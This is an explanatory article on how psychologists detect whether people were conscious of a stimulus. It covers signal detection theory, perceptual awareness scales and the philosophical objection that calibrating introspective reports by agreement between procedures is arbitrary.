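# Calibrating consciousness detection procedures by agreement, and the objection that this is arbitrary

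## How experiments decide whether someone was conscious of a stimulus

A consciousness detection procedure is a method for eliciting and analysing someone's behaviour to decide whether that person was conscious of a stimulus, such as a shape on a screen or a faint tone. Psychologists and neuroscientists rely on these procedures whenever they study consciousness. To find the brain activity that accompanies conscious seeing, for instance, they have to separate the times people saw something from the times they did not, and no instrument can measure this directly. A person is conscious of a stimulus, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like for her to perceive it. She perceives it unconsciously if her visual system registers it, and perhaps even uses it to guide her behaviour, but things feel to her just as they would if nothing had been there.

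Most procedures for detecting consciousness depend at some point on what people report about their own experience, and nobody else can inspect that experience to check the report. One remedy is to compare a procedure with a different one and trust it more when the two agree. Some philosophers object that the choice of standard is arbitrary, or that a report scientists believe only when it matches the standard adds nothing to what the standard already shows. The strength of these objections depends largely on what the procedures consist of.

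### One trial of a masking experiment

*Calibration in Consciousness Science*, by the philosopher Matthias Michel (2021), describes a typical experiment. A square flashes on a screen in front of a volunteer, and a second image, the mask, replaces it almost immediately. The mask disrupts the visual system's processing of the square and prevents a lingering after-image. The volunteer then presses one button to report whether the shape was a square or a diamond, and another to report whether they saw it or guessed. There may be two thousand trials. Experimenters usually vary how long the shape stays on the screen, so that it is obvious on some trials, invisible on others and doubtful on many.

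In a Type-1 task, volunteers judge something about the outside world, such as whether a shape is a square or a diamond, and the experimenter can mark the answer right or wrong. In a Type-2 task, they judge their own mental state, such as whether they saw the shape or guessed, and the experimenter has no known correct answer to compare with theirs. A Type-1-based procedure infers consciousness from performance on the Type-1 task alone, and much of the literature calls it an objective measure. A Type-2-based procedure also uses people's reports about their own seeing or confidence, and is called a subjective or introspective measure. Michel prefers the neutral labels "Type-1-based" and "Type-2-based" because pressing a button for "seen" is as publicly observable as pressing one for "square".

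Reports and performance disagreed as early as the 1880s, when Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested themselves on slightly different pressures applied to a finger. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) recounts that they chose the stronger pressure well above the 50% expected by chance, even on trials where they rated their preference at zero. A researcher who goes by reports will say that Peirce and Jastrow perceived the difference unconsciously, while one who goes by performance will say that they must have felt it faintly and been too cautious to admit it.

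Both approaches have drawbacks. Timmermans and Cleeremans point out in *How can we measure awareness?* that if accurate discrimination counts as consciousness, then accurate discrimination without consciousness is impossible by definition. An experiment can then no longer discover it. Reports at least concern what researchers want to know about, but they also depend on how people decide what to answer.

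### Sensitivity and the response criterion

The psychologist Charles Eriksen pressed that last point in the 1950s, which did lasting damage to the standing of reports. He drew on signal detection theory, a statistical framework that measures separately how well someone can tell a signal from noise and how readily she says the signal is there. As Spener explains in *Consciousness, introspection, and subjective measures*, any detector, human or otherwise, works against background noise, so even a blank screen produces some internal evidence of a shape. The observer therefore needs a response criterion, a benchmark for how much evidence is enough to answer "seen". A conservative criterion requires a lot of evidence, so she gives that answer less often than she would with a liberal one.

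Suppose that two invented observers, Ana and Ben, do a yes/no detection task. Half the trials contain a shape, half are blank, and after each one they answer "seen" or "not seen". The hit rate is the proportion of shape trials on which an observer answers "seen". The false-alarm rate is the proportion of blank trials on which she does so. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

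where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 gives 0, 0.84 gives about 1, 0.16 gives about −1, and 0.023 gives about −2.

In this invented example, Ana has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, so her d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Ben has a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.023, so his is about 0 − (−2) = 2. They are equally good at telling a shape from a blank. In the theory, the evidence on blank trials forms a bell curve centred on 0, and the evidence on shape trials forms one centred on 2. Ana answers "seen" whenever the evidence passes 1, halfway between the two centres, while Ben does so only when it passes 2. As a result, Ana says "seen" on half of all trials and Ben on roughly a quarter. Anyone who just counted their answers would conclude that Ana was conscious of 84% of the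 shapes and Ben of only 50%. Raw accuracy is also misleading, because Ana is right on 84% of trials and Ben on about 74%.

The same formula works for squares and diamonds if the experimenter counts answering "square" to a square as a hit and answering "square" to a diamond as a false alarm. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell the shapes apart at all.

An observer's criterion is easy to shift. Fines for false alarms make observers more conservative, and rewards for hits make them more liberal. Spener argues against taking reports at face value because it is hard to believe that visual experience itself comes and goes with the size of a fine, so some of the variation in reports must come from the way people answer. Critics of reports tend to skip her qualification that every answer passes through some decision, and that this alone does not make it biased. In a well-designed forced choice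 between two alternatives, observers have little reason to lean either way.

The correction that works for Ana and Ben does not work for reports of experience. The experimenter can compute d′ because she knows which trials were blank, but she does not know on which trials Ben experienced a shape, so she cannot count his hits and false alarms about his experience. An equal d′ also does not prove that Ana and Ben had equal experiences. Signal detection theory describes discrimination and decision, and connecting it with consciousness requires further assumptions.

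### Reading a pattern across many trials

Any single answer may be a fluke. Michel notes that the volunteer may have answered too fast, been inattentive or bored, or wanted a change after pressing "unseen" five times in a row. Researchers therefore mostly rely on patterns over a whole task or condition. They largely have to, because a hit rate or a correlation cannot be calculated from one trial. Such an analysis cannot establish whether the volunteer consciously saw any particular square. Some experimenters do sort individual trials into "seen" and "unseen" before comparing the two groups, and they have to accept that some trials will be misclassified. Running more trials averages out flukes but does not correct a steady bias such as Ben's strictness, which is the same on trial 2,000 as on trial 1.

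Zoltan Dienes and colleagues proposed two rules in 1995 for interpreting the patterns, and both are still widely used. The zero-correlation criterion is based on the idea that wholly unconscious perception should leave no correlation between people's ratings and their accuracy. If a volunteer is right more often when she says "seen" than when she says "guessed", the information behind her Type-1 answers also affects her ratings, which counts as a sign that at least some of it was conscious. The guessing criterion applies only to trials with the lowest rating. Accuracy above chance on those trials counts as a sign of unconscious perception, because she used information that she apparently did not know she had.

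Timmermans and Cleeremans describe the four possible combinations. The percentages here are invented examples for a task with two alternatives, where chance is 50%.

| Correct when she says "guessed" | Correct when she says "seen" | Verdict under the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | No sign of perception |
| 65% | 65% | Unconscious perception only |
| 50% | 85% | Conscious perception only |
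| 65% | 85% | Both |

Neither rule is conclusive. The 65% in the left-hand column might come from a volunteer who had a faint experience and did not think it worth mentioning. Timmermans and Cleeremans conclude that no pattern in the table can strictly demonstrate unconscious perception, because a report that missed some conscious experience would produce the same figures. The correlation is also inconclusive, because unconscious information might influence both the answer and the rating. Maniscalco and Lau's more refined index, meta-d′, expresses how much of the information behind the Type-1 answers was available for the ratings, on the same scale as d′. If meta-d′ equals d′, all of it was available. However, the index needs many trials, and it still measures people's knowledge of their own performance, which may not be the same as experience.

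### Confidence ratings and the Perceptual Awareness Scale

The question "Seen or guessed?" is coarse, so most experimenters now offer a graded scale. With confidence ratings, the volunteer reports how sure she is that her Type-1 answer was right, for example from "not confident at all" to "very confident". With the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS), she rates how clear her experience was.

Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard, who published the PAS in 2004, let their participants build it. They suggested that it start at "no experience" and end at "a clear image", but left the number of steps open. All five participants in the main experiment settled on four steps: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and an absolutely clear image. *Seeing without Seeing?*, a later study that used the scale with a patient, describes the second step as knowing that something was there but having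 no idea what, and the third as thinking one knows what it was.

The two scales can give different results on a single trial. Someone who notices a flicker but has no notion of its shape should choose "brief glimpse" on the PAS and "not confident at all" on a confidence scale, while someone with a strong hunch but no visual impression should give a low PAS rating and a high confidence rating. However, the PAS does not entirely separate experience from confidence. Its original wording, reprinted in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, defines the lowest step both by the absence of any impression and by the feeling that one's answers are mere guesses. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (2026) also objects that a rating concerns only the general visibility of "the stimulus" unless colour, shape and position are rated separately, as they were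 by Ramsøy and Overgaard. A "brief glimpse" then does not show whether the volunteer was conscious of the shape, which is what the Type-1 question was about.

### Different procedures, different verdicts

These differences in wording change the results. Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring consciousness*, showed 36 people a circle, square, diamond or triangle for between 16 and 192 milliseconds, followed by a mask. After naming the shape, one group of twelve rated it on the PAS, another rated their confidence, and the third placed an imaginary bet of 5 to 20 euros on being right (post-decision wagering). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but on trials given the lowest rating, where chance was 25%, accuracy was 27.9% with the PAS, 36.6% with confidence ratings and 42.0% with bets. By the guessing criterion, the PAS group showed barely any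 unconscious perception and the betting group showed a lot. The apparent onset also differed, at 80 milliseconds with the PAS and 48 with bets.

Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the PAS misses the least conscious experience. They reasoned that when one scale indicates less unconscious perception than another, people using the other scale have probably reported some conscious perception as a "guess". As they acknowledge, this assumes that people report unconscious information as conscious equally often on each scale. Dienes and Anil Seth disputed that assumption. They argued that a person who reports a "brief glimpse" may experience nothing that indicates which shape she saw, in which case her correct answer still rests on unconscious knowledge. The 27.9% result is consistent with both interpretations. In addition, a different small group used each scale, and the PAS group chose the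 lowest rating less often than the others, which made a departure from chance harder to detect at any given duration.

The same answers can also lead to opposite conclusions. The betting group's 42.0% was above chance. A Type-1-based procedure treats that as evidence that people were conscious of some of the shapes, while the guessing criterion treats it as evidence that they perceived some of them unconsciously. These differences between methods do not average out across the literature. *New methods, old questions* describes an experiment, designed to resist bias, in which participants made two judgements in a row and picked the one they trusted more. It found no unconscious perception. However, Jimenez and colleagues cite masking experiments in which performance and reports gave the same threshold of awareness.

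Reports and d′ diverge most sharply in blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in the corresponding part of the visual field. Yet when an experimenter makes them guess, they can detect a target there or tell which way it moves much better than chance, so their d′ is above zero. Researchers dispute whether these patients see nothing or see very poorly.

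### What calibration is meant to improve

Reliability, validity and accuracy are different properties of a procedure, though researchers often conflate them. A procedure is reliable if it gives the same outcome again under the same conditions. It is valid if the outcome reflects consciousness and not something else, such as a tendency to answer cautiously. It is accurate if it classifies people as conscious of a stimulus when, and only when, they were conscious of it. Ben's reports may be highly reliable, because he is always equally strict. They may also have a fair claim to validity, if he says "seen" more often as his experience gets clearer. They would still be inaccurate if he kept reporting faint experiences as "not seen".

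Fahrenfort and colleagues found in 2025 that punishing participants with financial penalties or unpleasant sounds changed the criterion by which they rated the clarity of what they perceived, and argued that this threatens the validity of such ratings. Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, replied that researchers had known of this weakness for decades without giving up on reports. In *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, Fahrenfort and colleagues agreed, but maintained that they had found something newer: a shifted criterion distorts estimates of both conscious and unconscious processing. This may happen because a strict observer reports faintly seen stimuli as "unseen", which makes unconscious processing look stronger, and reports only the clearest stimuli as "seen".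 Even if the weakness was already known, this is a serious error for anyone who wants to compare conscious and unconscious processing.

Calibration is the attempt to find and correct such errors. Michel distinguishes two forms. In concordance-calibration, researchers judge and correct a procedure by comparing its outcomes with those of a reference procedure, which is a different procedure for detecting the same thing. They might compare Ben's reports with his d′ at each duration and find that he still answers "not seen" at durations well beyond what he needs to tell shapes from blanks. In model-calibration, they compare the procedure's outcomes with those predicted by a model of how it works. Signal detection theory predicts that an observer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion will answer "seen" to 84% of the shapes, and that one who requires twice as much evidence will do so for 50%.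 Ben's answers fit the second prediction, so the researchers could reword his instructions or adjust his score. But the comparison with d′ helps only if d′ has some bearing on consciousness, and the adjustment helps only if Ben said "seen" so seldom because he was cautious, not because his experience was fainter than Ana's.

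## The argument that introspective procedures cannot be calibrated

If d′ has no bearing on consciousness, then comparing Ben's reports with his d′ reveals nothing about whether he leaves out some of what he experiences. According to the arbitrariness objection, every possible comparison with something other than introspection has this defect. Michel reconstructs the objection from the work of several philosophers. With its steps numbered, it runs:

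1. To calibrate a procedure by agreement, researchers need a different procedure that is also valid for detecting the same thing.
2. Only introspective (Type-2-based) procedures are valid for detecting consciousness.
3. Therefore, researchers cannot calibrate introspective procedures by agreement.
4. Therefore, when two introspective procedures give different outcomes, it is arbitrary to prefer one of them.

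In the experiment by Sandberg and colleagues, for example, the PAS and the bets gave different results on unconscious perception. If the objection is sound, no researcher could justify trusting one over the other.

The step from 2 to 3 is less secure than it looks, because the second premise leaves several introspective procedures available, and it is not obvious why the PAS could not be used to check confidence ratings. A defender of the objection has to say that the two are too similar to check each other. If Ben is strict on every scale he uses, his ratings will all agree and all be wrong. Michel, however, thinks comparing Type-2-based procedures can be informative when they are open to different errors.

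The step from 3 to 4 also has a gap, because researchers might still use model-calibration, which needs no second procedure. To close it, a sceptic has to add that introspection is too complicated to model, as Irvine and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel do.

### Blindsight and the second premise

The usual support for the second premise comes from blindsight. Because a blindsight patient's d′ is above zero, a Type-1-based procedure classifies her as conscious of a target she says she does not see. Many scientists believe her and conclude that Type-1-based procedures are not valid for detecting consciousness. If they are right, such a procedure cannot be the second one that calibration requires.

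This reasoning uses the patient's report to rule out the one procedure that might have checked it. Anyone who suspects that she has faint experiences she doesn't acknowledge will reject this reasoning. It also generalizes from one failure. Performance might be a poor guide to consciousness in people with damage to the visual cortex but a good guide in Ana and Ben, and Michel's reply to the objection builds on that possibility.

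Spener's 2020 chapter gives a reason to doubt objective measures that does not depend on blindsight. She writes that there is no objective measure that researchers widely agree captures consciousness itself and not just some capacity that may accompany it. To use such a measure, researchers have to assume a bridging hypothesis, for example that accurate discrimination, or a certain kind of brain activity, is a good marker of conscious experience. This shows that objective measures are indirect, which is a weaker claim than the second premise, since an indirect measure can still be valid. But the bridging hypothesis needs to be justified, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking people what they experienced.

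### Goldman on validating reports

The philosopher Alvin Goldman pressed this difficulty in a series of papers. In a 2002 passage quoted by Michel, he supposes that scientists find a variable, V, that correlates with verbal reports. In an invented example, V might be a brain response that occurs on 90% of the trials on which volunteers say "seen" and on 10% of those on which they say "not seen". Scientists could use V to validate reports, or to show that Ben saw a shape he called "not seen", only if V were itself an accurate measure of consciousness. Goldman asks how anyone could find that out without relying on reports. The 10% may be trials on which people saw the shape and failed to say so, or trials on which the response occurred without any experience. The correlation is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

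Psychologists had already tried to solve this problem. In the 1980s, Cheesman and Merikle placed the onset of conscious perception at the stimulus intensity where people begin to claim that they see something. They conceded that this lets people set their own thresholds so, as Spener recounts, they also asked for evidence that perception above the threshold affects behaviour in a qualitatively different way from perception below it. Such evidence would show that people's reports track some real change in how they process the stimulus. It would not by itself show that the change is from unconscious to conscious perception, because the labels "unconscious" and "conscious" still come from the reports. Goldman argued in 2000 that Merikle's attempts to validate introspection by independent criteria were unavoidably circular.

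Goldman conjectured that scientists who trust a volunteer's report are tacitly relying on their own introspection, which they cannot independently validate either, and he argued that a proper theory of justification allows this. In 1997 he had already rejected both the rule that scientific methods must be public and the weaker rule that someone must have validated them publicly. He therefore accepts something close to the third step of the objection without drawing the sceptical conclusion that scientists should stop using reports.

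Goldman introduced the phrase "problem of calibration" for a broader question. *Calibrating Introspection* (Spener 2015) quotes a 2004 passage in which he says that the problem arises for every scientific instrument and every cognitive capacity, and divides it into two parts. The first is to specify the conditions under which introspection succeeds. In Spener's example, someone who reflects too hastily may think she is exhausted when she is really very hungry. The second is to specify which kinds of mental state introspection tends to be accurate about under suitable conditions. A person might be right that she has a headache but wrong about how clearly she sees things she is not attending to. Asking where introspection succeeds presupposes that it may succeed somewhere, so this is a research problem that one could take up without accepting the arbitrariness objection.

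### Irvine on bias

In *Old Problems with New Measures in the Science of Consciousness*, the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine (2012) turned the difficulty into an argument against introspective methods. She considers how researchers could tell a biased report from a correct one. To know that Ben is too cautious, as most people would say he is, a researcher would have to know how many of the shapes he experienced. If introspection is the only way to find out, the researcher can only collect more answers from Ben, either with the same criterion or with a new one that nobody has checked. Irvine concludes that, without another point of reference, "even extreme biases cannot be discounted as bad". She points out that researchers' intuitions about the right way to report an experience may be biased too.

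Training does not obviously help. Suppose a coach works with Ben until he says "seen" as often as Ana. They now agree, but the coach may have corrected Ben's excessive caution or taught him to claim experiences he does not have. Psychologists faced this problem long before signal detection theory. Edward Titchener's laboratory manual of 1905 was partly a training course for introspective observers. Michel notes that Titchener's laboratory aimed to calibrate the observer, whereas researchers today also try to correct the experimental setting and the statistical analysis. Irvine reviewed two newer kinds of introspective training, as well as immediate retrospection, in which people describe an experience just after having it. In her view, proponents of these methods had not answered any of the earlier critics' objections, many of which were up to a century old.

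Irvine writes that introspection "is proposed to be" the only method. She takes this second premise from defenders of introspective methods and uses it against them. They could escape the objection by giving up the premise, but they would then have to explain what else counts as evidence of consciousness. Irvine observes that objective measures also have a problem, which is how to connect a behavioural capacity with consciousness.

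Irvine is also the most thorough sceptic discussed here. Spener reports that Irvine recommends abandoning subjective measures altogether, and Irvine also asks whether measuring consciousness is worth pursuing. Other critics do not go as far. Schwitzgebel offers researchers a choice between defining consciousness by some behavioural capacity and continuing to use reports despite their flaws. The neuroscientist Morten Overgaard, who helped create the PAS, thinks the field is just young and has not yet standardised its methods.

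### Spener's moderate scepticism

Spener, who often appears in lists of sceptics, writes in *Calibrating Introspection* that calibration seems "badly needed but beyond our reach". It is needed because there is growing evidence that people make mistakes about their experience and disagree radically about it, but it seems out of reach because nobody can see how to check introspection against other sources of information.

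Yet Spener thinks that rejecting introspection wholesale is not credible. People know by introspection that they have a headache or feel ravenously hungry, and even fierce critics usually concede some knowledge of this kind. But a strong intuition that introspection sometimes works does not tell a scientist which reports to use, and it is unclear how to weigh it against reasons for doubt. Spener's solution is to look for abilities that people could exercise only if some of their introspective judgements were right.

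Spener is similarly guarded in her 2020 chapter, where she writes that subjective measures "do not seem open to" being checked against one another. She adds that this matters because critics have separate grounds for worry, in particular that reports may reflect what people believe about consciousness rather than consciousness itself. Without such grounds, an unchecked procedure might still deserve some trust. The psychologist Anthony Jack and the neuroscientist Andreas Roepstorff, who are more optimistic, stress this presumption in favour of reports. They doubt that any normally functioning person could seriously believe she had never accurately reported her own emotions, confidence or focus of attention. They also cite experiments on perception, memory and problem solving in which carefully collected reports proved reliable.

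The experiments on problem solving don't directly answer the objection, though. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed rules for studying people who think aloud while they work on a task such as mental arithmetic. Since the task has a right answer, an experimenter can compare a volunteer's description of her method with her accuracy, speed and eye movements. The experimenter can also test whether talking changes how well the volunteer does. So there is evidence besides the report, but according to the second premise, there is no such evidence for conscious experience.

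### What privacy contributes

Much of the objection's appeal comes from the privacy of introspection. Philosophers commonly hold that introspection, by definition, yields knowledge only of one's own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the first-person condition, and allows that introspection may indirectly give us knowledge of other minds.

Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, illustrates this with a swimming pool. If one bather judges the water to be below 20°C and another judges it clearly above, at least one of them is wrong, because both felt the same water. But nobody can introspect another person's experience. If Ana and Ben are shown the same shape for the same length of time, and Ana reports a brief glimpse of it while Ben reports nothing, both reports may be correct.

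Mckilliam argues that this alone is not a deep problem. Scientists replicating a test of an antiviral drug cannot reuse the virus sample that the first test destroyed, so they use another sample and make sure that it does not differ in any relevant way. But researchers cannot always assume that two people's minds have no relevant differences. When Ana and Ben disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or their experiences may differ. A well-validated method that did not depend on introspection could decide between these explanations, but the sceptic denies that there is one.

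Privacy therefore explains why a second person cannot repeat Ben's introspection. But the second premise requires the stronger claim that every other way of investigating his experience is invalid, which does not follow from privacy. Even if introspection is the only direct access to experience, as Mckilliam grants, indirect evidence might still expose some errors.

Privacy also does not make reports unscientific as data. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini describes a person in an experiment as a self-measuring instrument, whose readings are words and button presses that anyone can record. On his account, experimenters should treat this instrument like any other: give it precise instructions, calibrate it carefully (perhaps by training) and interpret its readings cautiously. They may be able to do so without knowing much about how it works, just as skilled experimenters sometimes use apparatus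 they do not fully understand.

The philosopher Uljana Feest replied that researchers need to know a good deal about this particular instrument, introspection. They still disagree about what counts as introspection, as opposed to an ordinary report of what someone perceives, and about whether introspecting changes the experience under study. They also need a precise research question, since it affects how they design the experiment and what the answers mean. Feest expects progress case by case, with researchers learning how people produce their reports as they learn what the reports mean.

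The two positions are closer than they first appear. A commenter on the blog page *the unreliability of introspection* quotes a passage in which Piccinini recommends identifying the processes that generate introspective reports and how they malfunction. His argument answers the complaint that reports are private data, but everyone can agree that Ben pressed "not seen" on half of the shape trials and still disagree about what he experienced during them. If researchers calibrate him by training, they must still answer Irvine's question of how to tell whether the training made him more accurate.

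### Three objections that are easy to confuse with this one

The arbitrariness objection is that researchers have no valid procedure to compare reports with. The idleness objection, which Irvine pressed in 2019, is that a report adds nothing to a reference procedure if scientists trust the report only when it matches that procedure. The primacy objection is that measures such as d′ cannot correct introspection, because people learned from introspection that those measures are related to consciousness. A further objection is that when reports and performance conflict, as in blindsight, siding with either is arbitrary.

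Mckilliam calls this last complaint the "arbitrariness worry", while Michel uses "arbitrariness argument" for the numbered argument above. Michel's sceptic thinks introspection has no valid rival, whereas Mckilliam's allows that reports and performance may both be evidence of consciousness and asks how to choose between them. From here on, "arbitrariness objection" refers to the argument Michel describes.

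## Comparing two procedures and judging what their agreement shows

Agreement between two procedures is some evidence that they are accurate, because procedures with different weaknesses should rarely make the same mistake. The strength of that evidence depends on how the procedures are related, and two procedures can agree almost perfectly without providing much evidence that either is accurate.

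### Hacking's argument from coincidence

The best-known version of this reasoning comes from microscopy. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes small dots, called dense bodies, that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. They might have been part of the cell or a by-product of the instrument. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were a by-product. He mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, which let him photograph the same bit of cell with an electron microscope and then a fluorescence microscope. The dots were in the same places in both sets of pictures, and Skaer quickly saw that he had been wrong. The two microscopes use physical processes with almost nothing in common, so Hacking writes that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same arrangement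 of dots when no such arrangement existed in the cell.

Michel applies the argument to consciousness. He thinks that if two procedures that rely on different assumptions keep giving similar outcomes, the best explanation is that they detect the same thing with similar accuracy. If their outcomes differ, at least one of them is inaccurate.

Hacking concludes only that the dots are a real structure in the cell. He says we can accept this without knowing what they are, a question he leaves to biochemistry. He also calls the agreement an excellent but not conclusive reason to believe the dots are real. By the same reasoning, if Ana's reports and her d′ both rise sharply at the same duration, the rise probably reflects a change in Ana rather than an artefact of either procedure. The agreement does not settle whether that change is in her experience or in something else that affects both her reports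 and her performance.

Consciousness researchers also lack two advantages that Skaer had. First, an arrangement of dots is so detailed that two pictures of it would hardly ever match by luck, whereas two procedures that can only answer "conscious" or "not conscious" can match by luck half the time. Second, microscopists can test their instruments on the grid. The manufacturer draws it in ink at a large size and shrinks it photographically, so everyone knows which letters should appear. Consciousness researchers can't produce an experience of known clarity to test the PAS on. The nearest substitutes are blank screens and large pictures that stay in view for seconds, and almost any procedure gets those right.

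### Independent errors or complementary weaknesses

Most researchers who study measurement agree that comparing procedures helps, but they disagree about why. Michel describes two answers. Kuorikoski and colleagues (2012) say comparison is useful when the procedures are independent, meaning that they do not share sources of error, while Basso (2017) says it is useful when they are complementary, meaning that they have different strengths and weaknesses. Each procedure can fail in its own way, so convergence suggests that none of these failures has made the results very inaccurate.

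Independence is hard for consciousness detection procedures to achieve, because it requires that an error by one procedure not make an error by the other more likely. A volunteer's reports and her discriminations, for example, come from the same person looking at the same screen, so blinking makes both less accurate.

Complementarity is easier to achieve. Suppose a researcher wants to know how long a shape must stay on the screen before Ben becomes conscious of it. The estimate from his reports may be too long because he is cautious. The estimate from his d′ may be too short because unconscious information can let him guess accurately about shapes he doesn't experience. If these are the only serious errors, the true duration lies between the two estimates, so if both are 60 milliseconds, neither error can be large. The errors need not be statistically independent, but the researcher must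 know which way each procedure tends to err. Her argument would fail if Ben were a liberal rather than a cautious reporter at short durations.

### How much a match is worth

If two procedures are independent, a researcher can calculate what their agreement shows. In this invented example, each procedure is right on 80% of trials, both when the person is conscious of the stimulus and when she is not. Before looking at the outcomes, the researcher considers the two possibilities equally likely. Both procedures then give the outcome "conscious".

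If their errors are independent, they will both give that outcome on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the trials on which she is conscious of the stimulus, and on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the trials on which she is not. The probability that she was conscious of it is therefore

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94

One procedure alone would have given 0.80, so the second has added a good deal.

Suppose the second procedure repeats the first one's outcome on a random half of the trials and works independently on the rest. When she is conscious of the stimulus, the first procedure is right 80% of the time, and the second then matches it with a probability of 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9. Both outcomes are therefore "conscious" on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of these trials. When she is not conscious of it, both outcomes are "conscious" on 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12% of trials. The probability that she is conscious of the stimulus when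 both outcomes are "conscious" falls to 0.72 / 0.84, or about 0.86. If the second procedure always repeats the first, the probability is 0.80, the same as with the first procedure alone.

| Second procedure (invented example) | Trials on which the two agree | Probability that a shared outcome of "conscious" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the first | 68% | 0.94 |
| Repeats the first half the time | 84% | 0.86 |
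| Always repeats the first | 100% | 0.80 |

The procedures agree more often further down the table, but each agreement is weaker evidence. A researcher who chose the pair that agrees most often would pick the bottom row, where each agreement is the weakest evidence.

She also cannot tell from the rate of agreement which row applies. Two independent procedures would agree on 84% of trials if each were right about 91% of the time, but also if each were wrong about 91% of the time. A shared outcome would have a 0.99 probability of being right in the first case and 0.01 in the second. She therefore needs some prior reason to think the procedures do better than chance, which depends on how credible the reference procedure is to begin with.

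Agreement would be stronger evidence than in the independent case if the two procedures were never wrong on the same trial. If each were still right on 80% of trials, they would agree on only 60% of trials but would be right every time they agreed. This is the extreme version of what Basso means by complementary weaknesses.

### Correcting for luck

When most outcomes are the same, two procedures will agree often even if they have nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

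κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the procedures agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always agree.

In an invented experiment with 100 trials, each procedure classifies 90 shapes as "seen". Both classify the shape as "seen" on 85 trials and as "not seen" on 5, so they agree on 90% of trials. By chance they would agree on (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Kappa is low because the second procedure agrees with only five of the first's ten "not seen" classifications, and those are the trials that matter for studying unconscious perception. If each procedure had instead classified half the shapes as "seen", the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

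Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, so in the table above it rises from 0.36 to 0.68 to 1 as the second procedure copies more of the first one's results.

Many studies report a correlation instead of a rate of agreement. A correlation shows that two procedures put the trials in a similar order, but not that they place the onset of consciousness at the same point. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too low correlates perfectly with an accurate one. Similarly, Ben's ratings could rise and fall with his d′ across all durations even if he kept saying "not seen" at durations much longer than he needed to see the stimulus.

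### Agreement on the easy trials

Agreement about obvious and invisible stimuli is cheap, and it can conceal a complete lack of agreement on the doubtful trials.

In another invented experiment, half the shapes are obvious, and both procedures classify them all as "seen". A quarter are invisible, and both classify them all as "not seen". On the remaining quarter, which are doubtful, each procedure's classification is effectively an independent coin toss, so they agree half the time. Overall, they agree on 87.5% of trials and kappa is 0.73, which many researchers would consider respectable, but kappa is 0 on the doubtful trials alone.

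The remedy is to calculate agreement separately at each duration. In the experiment by Sandberg and colleagues, an average over all twelve durations would have hidden a difference between the scales. At the shortest durations, accuracy was close to chance whichever rating people gave. From 112 milliseconds upwards, ratings above the lowest step went with near-perfect accuracy on all three scales. The scales differed mainly at the durations in between. With the PAS, people were reliably more accurate when they gave the second-lowest rating than the lowest from 32 milliseconds upwards, but with confidence ratings and bets this was true only from 64 milliseconds.

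### Shared errors and trained reports

Ben's strictness is an error that all his report scales share. It can also affect a measure of brain activity, even though his reluctance to press "seen" should not change how his visual system responds to a shape. Researchers often sort their brain recordings into "seen" and "unseen" trials based on participants' reports, which carries the response criterion into the brain measure. Fahrenfort and colleagues demonstrated this distortion in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, using simulations and recordings of electrical activity from the scalp.

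The invented observers Ana and Ben show how large the effect can be. The shapes Ana reports as unseen have an average evidence of about 0.5 with her criterion of 1, compared with about 1.2 for Ben with his criterion of 2. His seen shapes also average more than hers, at 2.8 compared with 2.3. A brain measure that followed this evidence would show stronger "unconscious" processing in Ben, although they both process shapes equally well. If someone then cited the brain measure in support of Ben's reports, the support would not be independent, because his reports determined which shapes counted as unseen.

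Researchers can expose a shared error by changing its suspected cause. For example, they might fine Ben for false alarms. If his reports and the brain measure both shift but his d′ stays the same, the reports and the brain measure share an error that doesn't affect d′. Michel recommends comparing Type-1-based procedures with a range of Type-2-based ones, only some of which control for a given source of error. If the agreement is the same with and without the control, that source of error is unlikely to be producing the agreement.

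Training can produce agreement too. Irvine argued in 2019 that getting people's reports to match other evidence is the relatively easy part of checking an introspective procedure, because training can push reports in many directions. Researchers can have people practice artificial tasks until their visibility ratings match an objective measure. But then the researchers have to assume that the measure picks out only conscious perception, which is one of the things the reports were meant to help settle. Different measures and theories of consciousness give conflicting answers, so choosing a target for the training means favoring some of them over others.

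A trained observer may have moved from the top row of the table towards the bottom one. She has learned to reproduce the reference, so a match no longer tests anything. This doesn't mean that all training is useless. Teaching people what the steps on a scale mean is different from telling them after each trial which answer would have matched. Researchers can also record how well the reports agreed before training, and compare the trained reports with a measure not used in the training. If a coach trained Ben on his d′ and his reports then also matched some unrelated measure, the training would not explain the second match as easily as the first. Irvine doubts that such agreement would carry over to other tasks, which is a separate problem.

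### Signal strength as a common cause

Even when two procedures agree without a shared bias or any training, both may be measuring something other than consciousness. In his 2021 paper, Michel concedes that some third factor might influence people's discriminations as well as their ratings. But he says it is unclear what that factor would be, and finds it simpler to suppose that people base their ratings on what they consciously see.

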